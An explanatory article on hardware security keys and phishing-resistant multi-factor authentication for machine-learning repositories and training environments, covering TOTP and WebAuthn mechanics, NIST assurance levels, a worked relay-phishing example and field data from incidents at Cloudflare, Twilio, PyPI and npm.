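# Hardware security keys and strict multi-factor authentication for machine-learning repositories and training environments

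## What is being protected, and how people prove who they are

A hardware security key is a small physical device that proves who is signing in to an online account. Its owner plugs it into a USB port or holds it against a phone, then touches it to confirm. The key is one form of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which means signing in with at least two kinds of proof. These can be something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a phone or a key; or a bodily feature, such as a fingerprint. MFA with exactly two kinds of proof is usually called two-factor authentication (2FA).

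Developers of machine-learning models use multi-factor authentication (MFA) to protect the repositories where they keep models and code, and the environments where they train the models. In both, anyone who manages to sign in as a trusted researcher can generally do whatever that researcher can do.

### Repositories and training environments

A repository is a shared folder that records every change to its files. Programmers mostly use GitHub for code. Models are more often stored on Hugging Face, whose site, the Hub, also hosts 1.5 million datasets and as many small AI apps. A scan on 26 November 2026 counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Companies also keep private ones.

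The code in a model repository defines the model's structure and runs the training, and the model learns from the datasets. Many projects also store secrets (passwords and access tokens that automated jobs need) next to the code. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that are, for practical purposes, the model.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, beyond the reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, judged unrestricted abuse of the model "eminently feasible" for anyone with the weights. They can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their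 safeguards. People usually do this to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the method works just as well on a stolen copy.

A production training environment is the set of machines on which a company makes the models it means to release. The main component is a cluster, a large group of servers with AI chips that work on one job together. A scheduler decides which job runs on which machines. A training run periodically saves the current weights to storage as a checkpoint, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of weeks. Each checkpoint is a usable copy of the unfinished model, so a thief could steal one before the run ends. A build system turns the researchers' source code into the software packages that the cluster runs, so an attacker who controls the build system can decide what the cluster executes. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argues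 that making and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it", and that existing standards for secure software therefore apply with little change.

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes a training environment that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses Kubernetes to manage jobs. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was raising the security standards for such environments because its models were getting better at cyberattack and defence.

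### Copying and tampering

An intruder in a researcher's account can copy data or change it. Copying requires only read access and leaves the original untouched, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall a copy once it is taken. Model weights are the obvious target, but not the only one. RAND (2026) extended its earlier work on weights to algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods a laboratory uses to train better models.

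Tampering requires write access. An intruder who has it can replace a model with a poisoned one, add bad examples to a dataset or alter a training script, harming whoever uses the result. The five models in Faisal's report suggest how quickly poisoned models can spread. They contained a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer) and doctored chat templates, the text that frames a conversation for the model. An account named Mir2k uploaded two of the five on 22 and 24 November 2026, with the trojan placed after the last block of weights. By the time the Hub disabled all five, people had downloaded them 2,428 times. This required only an account that could upload files. The same files would presumably have spread much further under the name of a well-known laboratory, so a stolen publishing account is valuable even if every model in it is already public.

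A break-in can expose private data without altering public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 that began with a malicious dataset, not a stolen account. The disclosure reports access to internal datasets and service credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Passwords, codes, prompts and keys

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the sign-in rules that US federal agencies follow, and the current edition is the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). Its *Introduction* describes authentication as establishing that a person controls the secrets tied to an account, which gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same person who visited last week.

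The thing a user knows is usually a password. Biometrics play a supporting role. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allow a fingerprint or face only in combination with a physical device, and rule out voice recognition. In practice, a fingerprint mostly unlocks the phone or key that proves the user's identity. Services differ a good deal in how they handle the remaining factor, something the user has.

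The oldest common method is the text message. The service texts a short code to the phone number on file, and the person types it in. A criminal who persuades the phone company to move that number to another SIM card receives the codes instead. NIST lists delivery over the telephone network as its only "restricted" method, and a service that uses it must offer an alternative and warn users of the risk.

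An authenticator app generates sign-in codes without a phone signal. At set-up, the app and the service store the same secret key. Each then combines that key with the current time to compute the same short code, usually six digits, which the user copies from the app to the sign-in page. This code is called a time-based one-time password (TOTP). Under NIST's rules, the code must change at least every two minutes and the service may accept it only once. To check the codes, the service must keep a copy of every user's secret key, so a thief who breaks in and reads those keys can generate everyone's codes.

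With a push prompt, the user approves a sign-in by tapping a message on their phone instead of typing a code. An attacker who already has the password can send prompts repeatedly until the user approves one to make them stop. Because of these "authentication fatigue" attacks, NIST no longer accepts a tap alone. The user has to transfer a number or QR code between the sign-in screen and the phone.

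A hardware security key stores a cryptographic secret, called a private key, that it will not export. When the owner touches the device, it uses the private key to sign a challenge from the service. The open standards for this kind of sign-in are FIDO2 and WebAuthn, and the credential is called a passkey. A passkey on a security key is device-bound, meaning it cannot be copied off the device. Phones and laptops more often use synced passkeys, which a cloud account copies between the owner's devices. Losing a phone then doesn't lock the owner out, but the private key is only as safe as the cloud account.

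Security keys and passkeys both depend on public-key signatures, which let someone prove they have a secret without revealing it. The device generates two linked large numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives to the service at registration. It can use the private key to calculate another number, called a signature, for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made for that exact message with the matching private key, but nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the public one. At sign-in, the service sends a new random number (the challenge), the device signs it, and the service checks the signature. Because every challenge is new, an attacker can't sign in by replaying an old signature. The service stores only public keys, so a thief who copies its records can't use them to sign in.

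NIST calls a sign-in method phishing-resistant if it keeps usable secrets away from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in). Security keys and passkeys can meet this definition because of details of the sign-in protocol, but text codes, app codes and push prompts do not.

### From the laptop to the weights

A researcher might work for a company that trains models on its own cluster and keeps the finished ones in private repositories on Hugging Face. Systems check her identity or access rights at five points between her laptop and the weights: sign-in, session, token, cluster login and storage permission. She may well use her security key only at sign-in.

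Her browser first goes to the company's identity provider, a central service that confirms the identity of staff to other services, so that a single sign-on (SSO) gives access to many of them. OpenAI's research environment uses Microsoft's Entra ID as its identity provider. She types her password and touches the key.

People wouldn't tolerate doing that for every click, so the provider gives her browser a session, a signed-in state usually held as a cookie. The cookie is a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request, and it works without the key. NIST accepts browser cookies only as short-term secrets that keep a session going, and does not count them as authentication.

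Much of her work is done through terminal programs, which have no browser session. They need an access token, a secret string that lets a program act for her without signing in. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide describes how she gets one. She types a login command, and the program prints a web address and a short code. She opens the address in her browser, enters the code and approves the request. The program then fetches a token and saves it to a file on her laptop. The token expires, but it renews automatically as long as she keeps using it. An AI agent can start the same process on her machine, give her the address and code, and wait for her approval.

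What an access token lets someone do depends on its type. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a read token gives access to every repository the user can read, including their organisation's private ones. A write token also allows changes to repositories the user has permission to change. A fine-grained token covers only the models or other resources the user specifies. Git, the version-control program, accepts a token in place of the user's password. Hugging Face warns that if a token leaks, anyone can read or write to the user's private repositories until the user replaces it.

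Once a researcher logs in to the cluster to start a training run, her role determines what she can do. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* mentions role-based controls and an in-house tool, AccessManager, that gives researchers narrow permissions for a limited time. Anthropic recommends going further with two-party control, under which no one has standing access to production-critical systems, and anyone who needs access must give a colleague a business reason and get a time-limited approval. A correct sign-in doesn't show whether an employee is loyal. NIST acknowledges that its requirements address the theft of credentials, not a person who hands them over willingly.

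Before transferring any weights, Hugging Face's storage layer, Xet, requires a user's program to exchange the user's ordinary token for a storage token, as Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* explains. The storage token works for one repository and one branch (a parallel version of the files), and the exchange succeeds only if the ordinary token already grants permission to read or write there.

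Each check relies on an earlier one without repeating it. The storage token depends on the ordinary token, which depends on her approval in a browser she signed in to that morning with her security key. An intruder who copies the token file from her laptop bypasses the earlier checks, including the security key.

### Offering MFA and enforcing it

Strict MFA is a policy that requires every person to use a phishing-resistant method and allows no weaker method as a fallback. If a service makes 2FA optional instead, some users will not turn it on, and many of those who do will rely on text messages.

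A security key adds very little protection if the account still accepts a weaker fallback, because an intruder can choose which method to attack. If a researcher has registered a key but the sign-in page still offers to send a text message instead, a thief will target the text message. Saved recovery codes have the same problem, since NIST does not regard them as phishing-resistant either. Removing these fallbacks is difficult because people lose their keys and need another way to sign in.

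NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* divides sign-ins into three levels. At the middle level, every service must offer at least one phishing-resistant method, but ordinary users don't have to use it. Federal agencies must require their staff, contractors and partners to use such a method for federal systems.

| NIST level | Factors | Phishing-resistant method | May the private key leave the device? | Longest session |
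|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Optional | Yes | 30 days (recommended) |
| 2 | Two | Service must offer one | Yes | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle (both recommended) |
| 3 | Two | Mandatory | No | 12 hours (mandatory), or 15 minutes idle (recommended) |

A company that adopts strict MFA still has to decide whether to allow synced passkeys. They are phishing-resistant, so a strict policy can allow them, but NIST bars them from its top assurance level because a cloud account can copy their private keys off the device.

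## Why a security key resists phishing and a one-time code does not

A phishing site copies a genuine sign-in page at an address the attacker controls. Neither an authenticator app nor a security key reveals its stored secret to such a site, but the site can request whatever the user normally provides at sign-in. The app's code works for anyone who types it in, including the attacker, whereas a security key produces a signature that only one site will accept.

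### How an authenticator app calculates a code

M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, specified the calculation that authenticator apps use. Its inputs are K, the secret key that the app and the service share, and T, the number of complete 30-second intervals since the start of 1970:

T = ⌊seconds since 1 January 1970 ÷ 30⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so T is 1 after 59 seconds and 2 one second later. The code is then:

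code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

HMAC-SHA-1 is a keyed hash. A hash function scrambles its input into a string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input. Because HMAC-SHA-1 also mixes in a key, K, only someone who has K can calculate the right output for a given T.

The output is 20 bytes long, too long to type, so the truncation step shortens it. The program reads the last four bits as a number between 0 and 15, takes the four bytes that start at that position, drops the top bit and keeps the last six decimal digits. With the specification's test key, the string 12345678901234567890, and T equal to 1, the four bytes come to 1,094,287,082 and the code is 287082.

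An attacker is unlikely to guess a one-time code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and NIST requires a service to disable the method after 100 consecutive wrong attempts. An attacker therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, or about 1 in 5,000 if the service also accepts the previous code.

A one-time code is vulnerable to phishing because it is computed only from K and T, and neither depends on the website the user is visiting. The app may display "Hugging Face" above the digits, but that is just a label. The app has no connection to the browser, so it would show 287082 whether the user was looking at huggingface.co, a copy of it, or no website.

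The code also has to stay valid long enough for a person to read and type it. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that a service accept codes up to one 30-second interval old, to allow for network delay, so a code can work for as long as a minute. They chose a short interval partly because a third party who gets hold of an unused code can use it within that time. This leaves little time for someone copying digits by hand, but a program can do it in a fraction of a second.

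### A relay attack, second by second

In a relay attack, a fake site immediately passes the victim's password and code to the real site and keeps the resulting session. Suppose an attacker sets up huggingface-login.example (.example is reserved for illustrations) and obtains a certificate for it. The attacker owns that address, so the certificate is genuine and the browser shows no warning. A researcher who protects her Hugging Face account with an authenticator app then gets an email about a problem with one of her repositories. The timings below are invented but not unusual.

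| Second | What the researcher sees and does | What the attacker's server does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clicks the link and sees the Hugging Face sign-in page | Fetches the real page from huggingface.co and passes it on |
| 15 | Types her username and password | Submits them to huggingface.co |
| 16 | Sees a request for a six-digit code | Copies the request that huggingface.co has just sent |
| 24 | Reads the code in her app and types it | Submits the code while it is still valid |
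| 25 | Sees an error message and tries again later | Receives a session cookie from huggingface.co and saves it |

The real site worked as designed when it received the right password and a fresh code and gave a session to the computer that sent them. Making each code valid only once doesn't help, because the attacker is the first to use it. NIST suggests that a service may warn a user when the same code arrives twice, since someone else may have used it first. In a relay, however, the researcher's own submission never reaches huggingface.co, so the site receives no duplicate.

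Encryption doesn't help either. The researcher has a secure connection to the attacker's server, which has its own secure connection to huggingface.co, so the attacker can read everything that passes through the server. She is protected only if she notices that the address is wrong.

Codes sent by text message are just as easy to relay. The service picks them at random instead of calculating them, but the user still types them into whatever page is open. The attacker also has more time, since NIST allows up to ten minutes to complete this kind of sign-in.

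An attacker can also get past a push prompt, even though it gives the user no code to type. The attacker's server submits the stolen password to the genuine service, which sends a prompt to the researcher's phone. She approves it because she is in the middle of signing in.

Number matching, in which the user copies a number from the sign-in screen to the phone, defends well against authentication fatigue, because someone who isn't signing in has no screen to read the number from. NIST rejects versions that let the user pick from a short list, because a person who wants the prompts to stop might guess correctly. But number matching doesn't prevent a relay. The number appears on the attacker's sign-in screen, the attacker's server copies it to the fake page, and the researcher enters it on her phone.

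### Registering a key with one site

WebAuthn governs how websites and browsers use security keys. A companion protocol, CTAP, carries messages between the browser and the key, and together they make up FIDO2. The current edition of the WebAuthn standard is *Web Authentication* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

For simplicity, suppose that huggingface.co handles security keys itself, although in many companies the identity provider does. The researcher signs in by some other method and asks to add a key. The site sends her browser a random challenge, a meaningless identifier for her account and a site name. The site name, here huggingface.co, is the domain where the new credential will work. The standard calls it the relying party identifier.

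The browser first checks that that name is the page's own domain or a parent of it. According to W3C, a page at login.example.com can register a credential for login.example.com or example.com. It can't use m.login.example.com, which is a subdomain, or "com", which would cover every .com site.

If the site name passes the check, the browser forwards the request to the key, and the researcher touches the key to approve it. The key then generates a new key pair for this account at this site. It returns the public key and a credential ID, which the site stores in her account. The private key stays in the device, linked to the site name.

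Some security keys save memory by not storing the private key. They encrypt it, together with the site name, using a secret built into the hardware, and the site keeps the result as the credential ID. The site sends this ID back at each sign-in, and only the security key that made it can decrypt it.

A site can also request proof of the device's model, which is called attestation. The manufacturer supplies the device with a separate private key and a certificate for it, and at registration the device uses that key to sign the new public key and a model number. Identical devices share a model number, so it doesn't identify the owner. The site can't trust the number without the attestation signature, because any program could report it.

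For privacy reasons, the browser removes the signed attestation statement unless the site asks for it. A company that issues its own keys has good reason to ask, because it can then refuse key models it didn't buy and passkeys stored in software. For this purpose, W3C also defines an enterprise version that can identify the individual device. Browsers may release it only if a setting in the browser or the key allows it for that site. NIST recommends attestation for US federal agencies' internal systems.

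### Signing in with the key

At the next sign-in, the server generates a new random challenge, 32 bytes long in W3C's examples. It sends the challenge to the browser with the site name and the credential IDs it has on file. The browser checks the site name against the page's address again. It then writes a short record called the client data:

```
{"type":"webauthn.get",
 "challenge":"(the server's random value)",
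 "origin":"https://huggingface.co",
 "crossOrigin":false}
```

The origin is the full address of the site that made the request, including the "https". The browser fills it in from the connection it has open, and the page cannot set it. The last field records whether the request came from a frame embedded in another site's page.

The browser hashes the client data with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and passes the hash and the site name to the key. The key looks for a credential registered under exactly that name and waits for a touch. It also compiles a record of its own, the authenticator data. This contains a hash of the site name, a counter and a set of flags that show, among other things, whether anyone touched the device. The key joins the two parts end to end and signs the result:

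signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

An app code depends on a secret and the time. This signature depends on a secret, the server's challenge, the site name and the address in the browser. The server receives the signature with both records and checks that:

- the credential ID belongs to this user's account;
- the type is "webauthn.get", so that nobody can pass off a signature from registration as a sign-in;
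- the challenge is the one it issued for this attempt;
- the origin is an address the site really uses;
- the hash in the authenticator data matches its own site name;
- the flags show a touch, as well as a PIN or fingerprint if the site requires one;
- the signature is valid under the stored public key;
- the counter, if the device has one, is higher than last time, since a lower number suggests that someone has cloned the device.

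W3C warns that a site gets the full security benefits only if it follows the prescribed procedure. A programmer could easily leave out the origin check without noticing, because every legitimate sign-in would still succeed.

### The same attack against a key

As before, the researcher clicks the link and types her password, and the attacker captures it. But at second 16, huggingface.co requests a signature instead of a code. The attacker's server now has a challenge that only the researcher's key can sign, and the server can reach that key only through her browser, which has huggingface-login.example open.

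If a phishing page requests a signature for huggingface.co, the user's browser compares that name with the page's address. The name is neither the page's domain nor a parent of it, so the browser rejects the request with a "SecurityError". It does this before contacting any security key, so the user is never prompted to touch one.

W3C allows one exception, for organisations that use several domains. The owner of example.com can publish a list of related addresses, such as example.co.uk, in a fixed place on its server, and a browser that supports the feature will accept requests from those addresses. To exploit this, the attacker would have to add huggingface-login.example to the list at huggingface.co, which would require already controlling part of the real site.

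The fake page could instead ask for a signature under its own name. The browser permits this, since any site can use WebAuthn for itself. But the researcher's key has no credential for huggingface-login.example, so it has nothing to sign with. If the page sends the credential ID from the real site, the key still won't sign, because the site name doesn't match the one it recorded at registration. The page could persuade her to register a new credential, but that would create a new key pair whose public key huggingface.co doesn't have.

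If a faulty browser skipped its check and let the request for huggingface.co through, the key would sign, but the client data would contain the origin https://huggingface-login.example, so the real site would reject the login. The attacker can't correct the address afterwards, because any change to the client data changes its hash and the signature no longer matches.

The server's origin check also matters when the browser works correctly. Many organisations register credentials under their main domain so that they work on all its subdomains. If an attacker takes over a forgotten page at old.example.com, the browser will let that page request a signature for example.com, and the key will have a matching credential. Only the server can then stop the relay, by rejecting any origin it doesn't use for sign-in.

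None of these checks depends on the researcher recognizing the fake page, so even if she presses her key there, the attacker gets no signature that huggingface.co accepts. The attacker can still ask her to use a weaker method if the account has one. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed the known attacks in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* and concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

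### How the browser knows where it is

The checks depend on the browser correctly identifying the site it is connected to. The browser relies on the site's certificate for this, so WebAuthn works only on encrypted connections that the browser established without errors. An attacker who controls a café's wireless network could redirect traffic for huggingface.co to another machine, and the address bar would still show the real name. But the attacker has no valid certificate for huggingface.co, so the browser displays a warning. Even if the researcher clicks through the warning, the page can't use her key.

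An attacker could defeat this protection with a fraudulent certificate for huggingface.co and the ability to redirect the researcher's traffic. Her browser would accept the attacker's server as the real site, and the attacker could relay her signature. NIST therefore distinguishes two kinds of phishing resistance. WebAuthn uses verifier name binding, which ties the sign-in to the site's name. Channel binding ties it to the particular encrypted connection, so an impostor can't take a signature from the researcher's connection and use it on its own connection to the real site. US government smart cards use channel binding. NIST considers it more secure but accepts both.

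WebAuthn once had an option of this kind, called Token Binding. NIST's previous guidelines required it for a FIDO key to reach the top assurance level. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, complained that most major browser makers had since dropped support for it. Under the 2026 edition of WebAuthn, nobody is expected to use it any more, and NIST's current rules don't require it. The remaining gap seems narrow, because obtaining a false certificate and redirecting someone's traffic is far harder than sending an email with a link.

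### Touching the key and entering a PIN

Touching a security key proves something different from entering a PIN. The touch shows that a person was physically at the device and responded to this request, but an ordinary touch sensor can't tell whether that person is the key's owner. W3C calls this a test of user presence. Malware on the researcher's laptop therefore can't produce signatures from a key left in the USB port without someone touching it. NIST calls this property authentication intent.

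Entering a PIN or scanning a fingerprint is called user verification, and it is meant to distinguish the owner from other people. The key checks the PIN or fingerprint itself and never sends it to the site. The site receives only a flag in the signed data showing that the check succeeded. The flag doesn't identify the person, so the site can't distinguish between two colleagues who both know the key's PIN.

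A security key with a PIN counts as two factors because signing in takes both the device and the PIN. An attacker who steals the key or phishes the PIN still lacks the other factor. The PIN can be much shorter than a password because an attacker has to guess it on the device, which allows few attempts. NIST requires at least four characters and a lockout after no more than ten consecutive failures. A thief with ten guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a randomly chosen four-digit PIN.

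A password and a touch of the key also make two factors, and many companies use keys this way. But the password goes to the website, so a fake site can collect it, as happened at second 15. A touch with no password or PIN is only one factor, so anyone who picks up the key can use it.

A site that wants to drop passwords therefore has to be careful with its user-verification setting. W3C's default is "preferred", which means the browser asks for a PIN or fingerprint if the key supports one but lets the sign-in go ahead without it. Under NIST's rules, a sign-in counts as single-factor if the user-verification flag shows that the user skipped this step. W3C adds that the first time a credential sets the flag, the site shouldn't trust it and should ask for another equally strong factor. Otherwise, someone who stole a key that had no PIN might set one.

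### What NIST requires

NIST's current authentication guideline, SP 800-63B-4 (July 2025), defines phishing resistance so that the sign-in protocol must keep both secrets and "valid authenticator outputs" from an impostor. The definition applies whether the victim reached the impostor through an email or a search result.

NIST's definition of phishing resistance excludes one-time codes because it covers an authenticator's outputs as well as its secrets. In a relay attack, an authenticator app keeps its secret key safe, but the impostor receives the code it displays, which is a valid output. NIST rules out every method in which a person copies the output by hand, because nothing ties that output to the session in which it will be used. Only cryptographic methods that use name binding or channel binding can qualify.

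NIST's middle assurance level, level 2, accepts a password combined with an app code, a texted code or a code from a printed list. Ordinary users can ignore the phishing-resistant option, so an organisation can meet level 2 while most of them remain exposed to the relay attack described above. In its comments on the previous edition of NIST's guidelines, the FIDO Alliance objected that grouping codes and keys together "misleads implementers" into thinking they are equally strong. The current edition still groups them at level 2.

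Level 3 excludes codes. A user needs either a cryptographic device that requires a PIN or fingerprint, or a simpler device combined with a password or a separate biometric check. Each sign-in must use public-key cryptography and require a deliberate action from the user, such as touching the key.

The two levels also differ after sign-in. At level 2, someone who has been idle too long can resume the session with just a password or fingerprint, while at level 3 they have to repeat the whole sign-in, including the key.

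Level 3 bans exporting the private key to prevent its theft. Tying a signature to one site stops an impostor site from using it, but malware could still copy the private key from a laptop's memory, letting an attacker sign in to the genuine site from elsewhere. NIST therefore requires the device to generate, store and use the private key in protected hardware that the computer's main processor can neither read nor reprogram. Büttner and Gruschka (2025), in *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, judge that secure hardware makes it "nearly impossible" for anyone to obtain a private key. Either a separate security key or a security chip built into a laptop can meet the requirement.

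## What field data show about keys, codes and prompts

Security keys stop relay attacks that get past one-time codes, but this advantage matters only if attackers use relays. If nearly all of them just try stolen passwords, a texted code will stop almost as many as a key. Google counted attacks on its own users in 2018, and Microsoft did the same in 2022. Those counts are now mainly of historical interest, and the best recent evidence comes from individual break-ins.

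### Google's hijacking data from 2018

When a sign-in looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a country new to the user, Google asks for extra proof, such as a texted code. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) called these requests challenges in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. They looked back at sign-ins from February to May 2018, identified the hijackers' attempts, and calculated how often each kind of challenge stopped those attempts.

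The researchers studied three groups of attackers. Bots, which are programs that try stolen passwords in bulk, faced 300,000 challenges. Phishers faced 50,867. To find them, the researchers started with 400,000 accounts whose passwords phishers had stolen, then looked for sign-ins that seemed to come from the same attacker. Targeted attackers, who had gone after 214 particular accounts, faced 453 challenges. Google's *New research* (2019), a summary for the public, describes hackers for hire who charge about $750 to break into one account and may keep trying for more than a month. Google estimated that one user in a million faces this level of risk.

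The table shows the percentage of challenges that stopped the attacker, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Method | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100 ± 1 | 96 ± 1 | 76 ± 6 |
| Authenticator-app code | 100 ± 3 | 94 ± 7 | Fewer than 10 attempts |
| Prompt on a phone | 100 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 90 ± 9 |
| Security key | 100 ± 25 | 100 ± 28 | 2 attempts, both stopped |

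Every method stopped the bots, which had passwords but no access to the victim's phone. Phishers got past 4% of the text-message codes and 1% of the prompts. Doerfler and colleagues think they mostly used relays to do this. Relay attacks were therefore already happening in 2018, but were a small part of the problem for ordinary users. Targeted attackers got past text-message codes about a quarter of the time.

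Prompts may have worked better than texts, which contained only a code, because they gave the user more information. Google's prompt showed the location, operating system and type of device behind the sign-in, so an attentive victim could see that the sign-in wasn't hers. The researchers suggest other possible reasons: some attackers may have persuaded a phone company to hand over the victim's number, and a texted code could stay valid for hours or even days.

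The perfect results for security keys rest on very little data. Margins of error of 25 and 28 points are consistent with about a dozen attempts each. Google's public summary reported that "zero users that exclusively use security keys" fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. It didn't mention how many such users attackers had targeted, and the paper records only the two attempts in the table.

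The percentages for prompts and codes also somewhat overstate the protection they provide. The researchers counted a challenge as successful whenever the attacker didn't pass it, even if the attacker never tried. Phishers skipped 45% of the prompts and 38% of the text-message challenges to look for another way in. A targeted attacker could also try again. If each attempt against a texted code had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but some successful attackers went through as many as nine challenges.

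Doerfler and colleagues warn that their sample isn't random, since it includes only attackers Google already had intelligence on, and that attackers' methods change.

### Microsoft's 99% estimate

The widely repeated claim that MFA reduces the risk of compromise by 99% comes from Microsoft. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect for business accounts on Azure Active Directory, the identity provider now called Entra ID, between April and September 2022.

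Microsoft can't investigate every account, and many victims change their password without telling anyone. The researchers therefore borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to count things people underreport, such as drug use. Specialists examined a set of accounts with suspicious activity and confirmed 1,525 break-ins at accounts with MFA and 15,195 at accounts without it. The researchers then took random samples of all accounts to estimate p, the share of all break-ins that the specialists had caught. Apart from a small statistical correction, the rest is division:

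total break-ins ≈ confirmed break-ins ÷ p

For accounts with MFA, p was about 2.6%, which gives 59,414 break-ins, or 0.0079% of these accounts. For accounts without MFA, p was about 0.2%, which gives 7,085,925 break-ins, or 1.0071%. The reduction in risk is therefore 1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071, or 99.22%.

This result depends heavily on p. If the specialists had caught only 0.2% of the break-ins at MFA accounts too, the same calculation would give a reduction of about 91%. The specialists looked only at accounts that had already aroused suspicion, and a careful relay attack might not arouse any. Accounts with MFA probably also differ in other ways, because each organisation's administrators decide whether to require it, and those who do are likely to take other precautions.

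Meyer and colleagues also studied accounts with leaked passwords. Attackers got into 1.44%, or about 113, of the 7,861 accounts with MFA where they had tried the right password. The failure rate was 1.66% for texted codes, 0.99% for app codes and 0.97% for app notifications. The researchers describe the overall result as a 98.56% reduction in risk, but they had no comparison group without MFA, so the figure is better understood as the percentage of attacks that MFA blocked.

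Microsoft's figures don't report results for security keys or phishing separately. An attacker who finds a password in a leaked database usually isn't in contact with the victim, so can't trick them into entering a code. The estimates therefore mainly show that MFA works well against attackers who have only a password. Google's summary attributes most attacks to bots of this kind, so the benefit is large, but the estimates are little help in choosing between a key and a code. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) still repeats the 99% figure, while noting that attackers can bypass MFA with phishing or a stolen session.

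### Google's staff and the 2022 phishing campaign

In early 2017, Google began requiring its employees to use security keys instead of codes from its authenticator app. In July 2018, when it had more than 85,000 employees, Google told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the change.

More than a year without a known takeover is a good record for such an attractive target. But Google didn't disclose how many takeovers it had when staff used codes, so outsiders can't calculate the improvement. Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) cautioned that Google's statement doesn't rule out other successful phishing. For example, an employee might give a password to a fake site without losing control of the account.

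Three employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, entered their passwords on a phishing page in July 2022. Cloudflare (2022) reports that at least 76 employees received text messages in less than a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's sign-in page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page immediately forwarded each password to the attacker and then asked for a one-time code. Cloudflare doesn't use such codes, because it requires a security key for every application. The company saw in its logs that the attacker tried to sign in with the correct passwords and failed at the request for the key.

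These logs are better evidence than Google's statement because they show the phishing succeeding and the sign-in then failing at the security-key check. Cloudflare's other defences also helped. Staff began reporting the messages within a minute, and the security team blocked the address on company devices, ended sessions and suspended accounts. Once a victim had entered a code, the fake site also started a download of remote-control software. A security key would not have stopped that download, but nobody at Cloudflare reached that step.

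The same campaign succeeded at Twilio, which other companies use to send text messages. Staff entered their sign-in details on fake pages similar to those used against Cloudflare, and according to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the intruders used these details to reach internal tools. The last unauthorised activity was on 9 August, several weeks after the first messages. The breach affected 209 of Twilio's customers. The intruders also registered their own devices on 93 accounts at Authy, an authenticator app that Twilio owns. One affected customer was the messaging app Signal. SecurityWeek reported that the breach affected 1,900 Signal users, whose phone numbers the attackers tried to register on new devices. Twilio's report doesn't specify which second factor its staff had been using. The company gave all its staff FIDO2 keys after the breach.

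The attackers had collected codes from many other companies. *0ktapus campaign*, the security firm Group-IB's analysis of the stolen records, identified 136 victim organisations and 9,931 sets of credentials, 5,441 of which included an MFA code. More than half the sets therefore included a code, whereas the phishers in Google's 2018 data passed only 4% of text-message challenges. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Group-IB counted collected codes, not completed sign-ins. Still, these attackers evidently collected codes routinely when phishing, and Group-IB considered their methods unremarkable.

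### The phishing of package maintainers in 2025

Companies that train models also depend on how securely outside software maintainers sign in to their accounts. A training environment typically installs many software packages from PyPI, the public registry for Python, and the tools around it may use packages from npm, the equivalent for JavaScript. Code in a malicious package can run with the same permissions as the program that installs it, so anyone who takes over a maintainer's account may be able to run code in many organisations.

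In July 2025, PyPI users received emails asking them to verify their address. PyPI (2025) warned at the time that the emails came from pypj.org, one letter different from the real pypi.org. The link led to a relay that displayed the genuine site. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025), the attackers took over four accounts and created two access tokens. They used one account to publish two malicious versions of num2words, a package that spells out numbers. The owner deleted the first, then found the second and a token he hadn't created. PyPI received its first report of the emails on a Saturday, and the registrar suspended the domain about 47 hours later, on Monday.

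PyPI concluded that the relay could have defeated app codes but not security keys. According to the programme of EuroPython (2026), a programming conference, WebAuthn stopped the attack "cold". Neither source gives the number of people with security keys who visited the fake site, so both claims rest mostly on how the protocol works. Some old accounts without 2FA were less exposed to this attack because PyPI would have made their owners confirm their email address and set up 2FA first, and its confirmation email linked to the real site.

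On 8 September 2025, a similar attack on npm had a much wider reach. The attackers emailed developers, telling them to update their 2FA settings. Josh Junon, who helped maintain some of the registry's most popular packages, entered his password and a one-time code on a fake site. The attackers locked him out by changing the email address on his account, and added malicious code to at least 18 packages. Together, the packages had more than two billion downloads a week, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The code ran in web browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attackers.

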